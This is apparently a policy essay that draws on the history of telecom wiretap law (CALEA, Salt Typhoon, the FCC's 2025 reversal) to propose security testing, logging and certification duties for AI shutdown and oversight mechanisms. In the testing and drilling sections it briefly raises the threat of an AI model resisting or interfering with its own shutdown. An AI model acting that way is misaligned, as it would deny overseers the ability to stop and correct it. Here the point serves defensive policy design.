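For AI, the yearly figures should count queries, flags and shutdowns separately. They should include orders and accounts affected, as well as requests providers refused, notices judges delayed and activations auditors could not explain. If a provider received only one order, publishing that figure promptly might tip off the target, so small numbers could be published late or as a range. American companies already report national-security requests in ranges, but some start at zero, so readers may not be able to tell whether there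 were any requests.

### Late discovery and sensitive records

A record helps only after misuse has happened. Greek investigators eventually worked out who had called whom, when and for how long, but they could not undo the eavesdropping, and a record cannot undo the theft of prompts either. Frequent checks are more useful against a hidden flag or a slowly throttled model, because the harm continues until someone stops it.

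The records are also sensitive, because a full list of activations is a list of targets, and intruders have sought such lists in several break-ins since 2010. But the auditor doesn't have to see the names. The court and the provider could each use the same secret key to replace account numbers with codes, and send the auditor only the codes. In the example with ten orders and twelve taps, ten codes would match, and the auditor would learn nothing about those people. Only the other two taps would need investigating, and a judge could approve revealing who the targets were.

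## Paying for, testing and enforcing the duty

Somebody has to pay for separate record systems, frequent checks and outside inspectors. When Congress passed CALEA, it offered carriers $500 million towards making their networks tappable. The money probably covered about a third of the cost, and very little of it went to testing.

### What the $500 million bought

The fund was for altering equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for anything newer themselves, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a 2006 report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The cut-off date was sensible, because designing a function into a new switch is cheaper than adding it to an old one. But it depended on carriers soon knowing what to buy. In March 1998, the Office of the Inspector General found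 that carriers had not modified any equipment and the FBI had not paid them anything. The two sides still disagreed about what a switch had to do to qualify. By then carriers had been buying new switches at their own expense for three years.

A later audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists where the money went between 1997 and 2007.

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licences for interception software | $451.7 million |
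| Deployment, activation and testing | $7.5 million |
| Taken back by Congress | $40.3 million |

Under the licences, the FBI paid manufacturers for developing the software, and carriers could then obtain it for their switches. This saved paying each carrier to solve the same problem, but the carriers still had to install the software and turn it on, and many had not. Bradner (2007), a technology columnist, reported an FBI estimate that only 10 to 20 per cent of landline switches complied with CALEA, compared with half of older mobile switches and 90 per cent of newer ones. These figures were uncertain because neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many carriers there were.

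In 1999 the FCC accepted an estimate that the whole job would cost about $1.33 billion, including the extra functions the FBI wanted. The government spent about $459 million, so if the estimate was right, carriers had to cover nearly two-thirds of the cost. Landau recalls that the shortfall led to several court fights. The government provided no money for the 2005 extension to broadband.

Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If an interception system costs $200,000 a year to run, a carrier with two million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 pays $20. Small carriers therefore had good reason to hire an outside firm that could spread the cost over many clients, although Landau puts more weight on how complicated the work was. A law that imposes the same duty on a small AI company will probably lead it to hire an intermediary too, so the drafter should set security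 rules for intermediaries from the start.

The largest model providers do not need a subsidy, because they already use most of the necessary functions and the AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies with large revenues. Public money would be more useful for smaller providers and for the regulator. If a government does pay for equipment, it should hold back part of the money until an inspector has seen the function work. It should also pay the provider's reasonable costs for each order, as American wiretap law requires, because paying for every request gives officials some reason to ask for less.

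### Why carriers neglect a function they do not use

Paying a carrier to install a wiretap function does not give it a reason to secure that function, which it does not use itself. Managers who approve spending on wiretap security have few visible results to report.

The carrier also escapes much of the harm from a break-in. In 2011 Landau told Congress that a defence contractor that fails to secure its network may lose thousands of its own files, but a communications provider's failure harms millions of other people's communications. Those people cannot inspect a carrier's wiretap system before choosing a telephone contract. Police will complain if a recording fails to arrive, but they may not notice an intruder reading the list of targets.

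Compulsory testing is most needed for the parts of an AI service that only an authority will use, such as a tool for exporting one customer's records or a shutdown procedure for an emergency that may never happen, because model providers would have equally weak incentives to protect them.

### Testing before and during use

The FCC was responsible for CALEA's security rules, but Landau recalls that when she met its engineers and lawyers in 2011, they had never considered requiring threat modelling. She says she needed most of the meeting to make them understand her question about it. By then, researchers had published flaws in wiretapping equipment, and the Vodafone Greece case had been public for five years. Landau's account is one participant's recollection, published 13 years after the meeting.

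Dickie George, once the NSA's technical director for information assurance, told Landau that there were security problems in every switch the agency tested. He said several large manufacturers had submitted their switches because the Defense Department would use only those the NSA had tested. Landau does not report how many switches the NSA tested or how serious the problems were. Still, the account suggests that manufacturers would submit to testing when a big customer insisted. Ordinary telephone customers, however, relied on switches that might never have had such a test.

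Testing whether a wiretap system works does not show whether it is secure, because the system could deliver every call on time and still let an intruder read the list of targets. An NSA colleague told Landau that the designer of a refrigerator has to worry about random power surges, whereas on the internet somebody is deliberately trying to cause harm. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI spent $4.6 million from the CALEA fund in 2006 and 2007, including less than $100,000 on carrier testing.

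As a legal requirement for an AI oversight mechanism, testing could have five parts:

1. Before building the mechanism, the company writes a threat model. It has to consider dishonest employees, foreign intelligence services and, for a shutdown control, the AI model itself.
2. Before the mechanism goes into use, specialists who did not build it try to misuse it. The company may not switch it on until it has fixed every serious flaw.
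3. The specialists return every year, and after any major change to the way the company stores records or activates the mechanism.
4. The company fixes serious flaws within a set time, perhaps 30 days, and the specialists check the repair.
5. The regulator receives the results, including any flaw that the company has decided not to fix and the reason.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposed Secure American Communications Act would impose something similar on carriers. They would have to evaluate their systems every year and have an independent evaluator do the same, according to TechRadar's *Salt Typhoon hack*. Annual tests alone could leave major changes untested for months, because a company that passed in January could replace its whole login system in February.

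### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

Section 105 is CALEA's main security provision. As codified, it requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" can start only with lawful authority and an employee's intervention. On 15 January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the FCC ruled that this sentence requires carriers to protect their networks against every unlawful interception. It reasoned that if only authorised interceptions may happen, carriers must prevent all others.

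The FCC said that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting each employee's access. A carrier that did not fix known flaws would also appear to fall short. The precautions had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer or a supplier and then move to the surveillance system. The FBI had described hackers making that kind of move at two carriers. According to the National Law Review, the FCC also proposed rules that would have required carriers, broadcasters and others to write security plans, with a certification every year.

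Three trade associations, for the wireless, cable and broadband industries, asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. EPIC opposed them. On 20 November 2025, after a change of administration, the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules. FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's legal reasons:

- The FCC can enforce its own rules under CALEA, but only courts can enforce the statute directly. The January ruling announced a duty without adopting a rule, and the public had no chance to comment first.
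- Section 105 covers interceptions inside a carrier's switching premises, not its entire network.
- To intercept a communication is to capture it while it is travelling. Passwords and access limits also protect stored data, which section 105 does not cover.

The first two reasons are strong. The words about switching premises are in the statute, and the January ruling gave no convincing reason to discount them. Wyden had asked the FCC in 2024 for formal rules on wiretap security, and issuing them would have avoided the objection about procedure. EPIC pointed to several provisions that let the FCC make such rules. The majority replied that a power to make rules did not justify a ruling issued without them.

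The third reason matters most to anyone drafting an AI law. If Salt Typhoon copied the court-order information from a database, the copying was not an interception under the majority's reading, and section 105 did not forbid carriers to leave that information exposed. Another part of CALEA requires carriers to protect information about government surveillance but does not list any precautions. An AI provider's prompts, watch lists and activation records are nearly all stored data, so a statute that borrowed section 105's wording would protect very little of what an intruder would want.

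The majority's policy argument is weaker. The FCC called the January duty vague and said that cooperation worked better, citing the carriers' promises to repair flaws faster, review access and share warnings about attacks. But it also wrote that the hackers had used publicly known vulnerabilities and other "avoidable weaknesses", which basic compulsory precautions are meant to address. Much of the evidence that carriers had improved came from the trade associations, which described steps that "some" carriers had taken "where practical". The associations' best point was that companies cannot defeat a hostile state alone. That is a good reason for the government to share intelligence with them, as USTelecom's *Effective Cybersecurity Requires “a Whole-of-Society” Approach* recommends, but companies are still responsible for changing default passwords.

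Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary agreements without penalties would not stop state-backed hackers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell had urged the FCC to keep what she called "a commonsense acknowledgement" of carriers' responsibilities.

The ruling lasted ten months. An AI statute should therefore contain the security duty itself, cover stored records and every system that could give someone access to them, and let the regulator enforce the duty directly. The regulator can write detailed rules on passwords and repairs, and update them after public comment.

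### A voluntary bill and a withheld report

On the day of the FCC vote, Senator Mark Warner said that voluntary measures alone "have not been sufficient" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Ten months later, he and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which relies on voluntary measures. A working group of officials and industry members would recommend security practices, and carriers could choose to have an independent assessor certify that they followed those practices.

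Cruz argued that "rigid federal mandates" soon become outdated, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The bill's working group would review its advice every two years and after major incidents. Regular review is a sensible way to keep technical detail current, but a legislature could also require it for compulsory rules. Some precautions also go out of date slowly. Biden administration officials said that up-to-date repairs, secure settings and stronger logins for administrators would have made the Salt Typhoon campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China.

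The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are worth copying. Members would have to disclose financial interests publicly and stay out of votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. But the bill lists carriers, equipment makers, software firms and academics without reserving a place for privacy groups. Companies can also decline certification, so customers would learn most about the companies that least needed to be certified.

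Congress had to debate these questions without evidence that the government already held. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found that US telephone networks could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". It described weaknesses in SS7 and Diameter, the systems that networks use to exchange instructions about calls and subscribers. CISA withheld the report for four years. Wyden's office received a briefing on it in 2023, and he and Warner later demanded its release, calling it unclassified (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report*). The Senate passed a bill on the subject in July 2025 (Bill Sponsor, *Telecom Cybersecurity Transparency Act*, 2025). The report became public on 19 November 2026, after EPIC obtained it through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

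Wyden told Gallagher that earlier publication would have given Congress time to pass security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is doubtful, because the campaign seems to have begun in 2019 and former officials say the hackers did not get in through SS7. CISA may have had reason to hide details that would help an attacker. But the secrecy mainly kept the weaknesses from voters and most legislators, since foreign spies, according to EPIC, were already using them.

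### What the AI bills leave out

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act provides no money, so CISA would have to use its existing budget to write the rules, investigate violations and check that companies had obeyed orders. The companies can afford their side of the work. The regulator is more likely to run short of money, and charging the covered companies a fee would be one way to prevent that.

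The bill also does not require companies to protect the shutdown controls against intruders or to test them before an emergency. CISA could subpoena documents, but these would include test results only if the company had run tests. A company might therefore believe for years that its shutdown switch worked and discover a fault only in an emergency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does more about testing and security, at least in its July text, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. Large AI developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it. The plan would have to explain how the developer protects its model weights from theft and responds to serious incidents. But it would not have to cover shutdown tests, logging, or the protection of stored prompts and shutdown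 controls. If a developer's plan left out shutdown tests, the auditor could find full compliance even if no one had ever run one. A drafter could close this gap by requiring plans to cover these subjects.

### Who should certify the mechanism

A company's own engineers know its systems best and should test them constantly, but they should not issue the certificate. A manager who wants to release a product on time can pressure an employee who finds a flaw the day before. An outside tester is less exposed to that pressure, but a company that chooses and pays its tester can choose a more lenient one the next year.

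The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. It would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. It would also require the largest developers to get assessments from organisations that the government has licensed as independent of the AI industry. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a proper remedy. This gives assessors a strong reason to report problems. For shutdown and logging functions, the regulator should also choose the tester from a list of licensed firms, and the company should pay a standard fee.

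The harder question is whether the agency that wants to use a mechanism should also oversee its security. It has an interest in making sure the mechanism works, and it may know more than anyone else about foreign hackers. But it also has reasons to accept risks that fall on other people. The FBI ran the CALEA fund and spent nearly all the money on obtaining interception software. If a security test found a flaw that would take six months to fix, an agency in the middle of an investigation might prefer to keep the mechanism running.

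Under the Kill Switch Act, CISA would write the shutdown rules, advise on emergency orders and check compliance. Officials who had advised shutting down a model would also judge whether their own rules had prepared the company to do so safely. This conflict of interest is milder than it would be for the FBI, because CISA is a security agency.

Besides being separate from the investigators, the overseer needs its own security engineers, a budget that the user agency does not control, and the power to suspend an unsafe function over that agency's objections. The FCC, for example, did not conduct wiretaps, but its staff had never considered threat modelling. The user agency can help design the tests and should see the results that affect it.

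### Drilling a shutdown without cutting off users

A provider can test most of a shutdown without interrupting service, if it divides the work into several drills.

| Drill | What it checks | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive a test order, sometimes a forged one, and carry out every step except the last | Whether approvers answer at night and spot a forgery | Nothing |
| Staff suspend accounts that the provider created for testing | Whether account controls work, including on agents already running | Nothing |
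| The provider moves users off one group of machines and shuts down the model there | Whether the control reaches those machines and everything on them stops | Perhaps a brief delay |
| Specialists try to stop a model that has instructions to resist, in a sealed copy of the system | Whether the model can interfere | Nothing |
| The provider uses the emergency procedure to retire an old model | Whether every copy stops at the same time | The loss of a model they already knew was going |

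The last and most realistic drill is a full shutdown, practised when a provider withdraws an old model. Providers do this regularly and warn customers months ahead, so they could use some of those dates for drills with no extra disruption to users. Hospitals and banks could practise switching to a backup on the same day. The provider should keep the old model ready to restart for a few days, in case a critical customer has missed the warning.

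A few successful drills are weak evidence that a switch is reliable. If a switch has a chance *p* of failing each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A switch that fails 14 per cent of the time would still pass 20 drills in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 successful drills cannot confidently rule out a switch that bad. It would take about 300 successful drills to provide equally strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 per cent. Nobody will shut down a whole model 300 times, but a provider can easily test account suspensions and single groups of machines that often. The calculation also holds only if drills resemble emergencies, so some should come without warning and at inconvenient hours.

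Logging needs a separate test. An inspector could ask authorised staff to look up 200 conversations in test accounts over several weeks, without telling the team that keeps the activation records. If the records show only 194 lookups, six went unrecorded, and a dishonest employee could have looked up a real user's conversation without leaving a record either. This test would catch missing entries, which a tamper-evident log cannot reveal. The conversations are invented, so no user's privacy is at risk.

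### What to publish

A short public report on each mechanism would let customers and legislators see whether the duty was working. It should give the dates of the tests, who ran them, how long the specialists spent testing, how quickly the shutdown worked, how many serious flaws the specialists found, and how many of those the company repaired on time. It should leave out instructions that would help somebody exploit a flaw.

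Publishing only the number of flaws would make careful companies look worse. One provider might report two flaws after its own staff searched for an afternoon, while another reports 19 after outsiders tested its systems for three weeks, and confirms that it has repaired 17. The second is probably safer, but readers can tell only if the reports describe the testing and the repairs. A certificate based on these tests should not protect a company from lawsuits, because a mechanism that passes can fail months later. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a Senate proposal that would limit big technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them.

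Technical details could stay secret until the company has repaired the flaw, but for no more than perhaps a year. After that, the regulator would have to publish them or persuade an independent inspector that publication was still dangerous. The inspector would review the decision every six months, so an agency could not shelve a report for four years. Legislators should always receive the full report.

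The Kill Switch Act's exemption from freedom-of-information laws would make such a rule harder for outsiders to enforce. EPIC obtained the 2022 report by suing, but a group that sued for records of a company's failed shutdown tests could not obtain them. The exemption should cover the details of unrepaired flaws, but not whether a test took place or whether the switch failed it.
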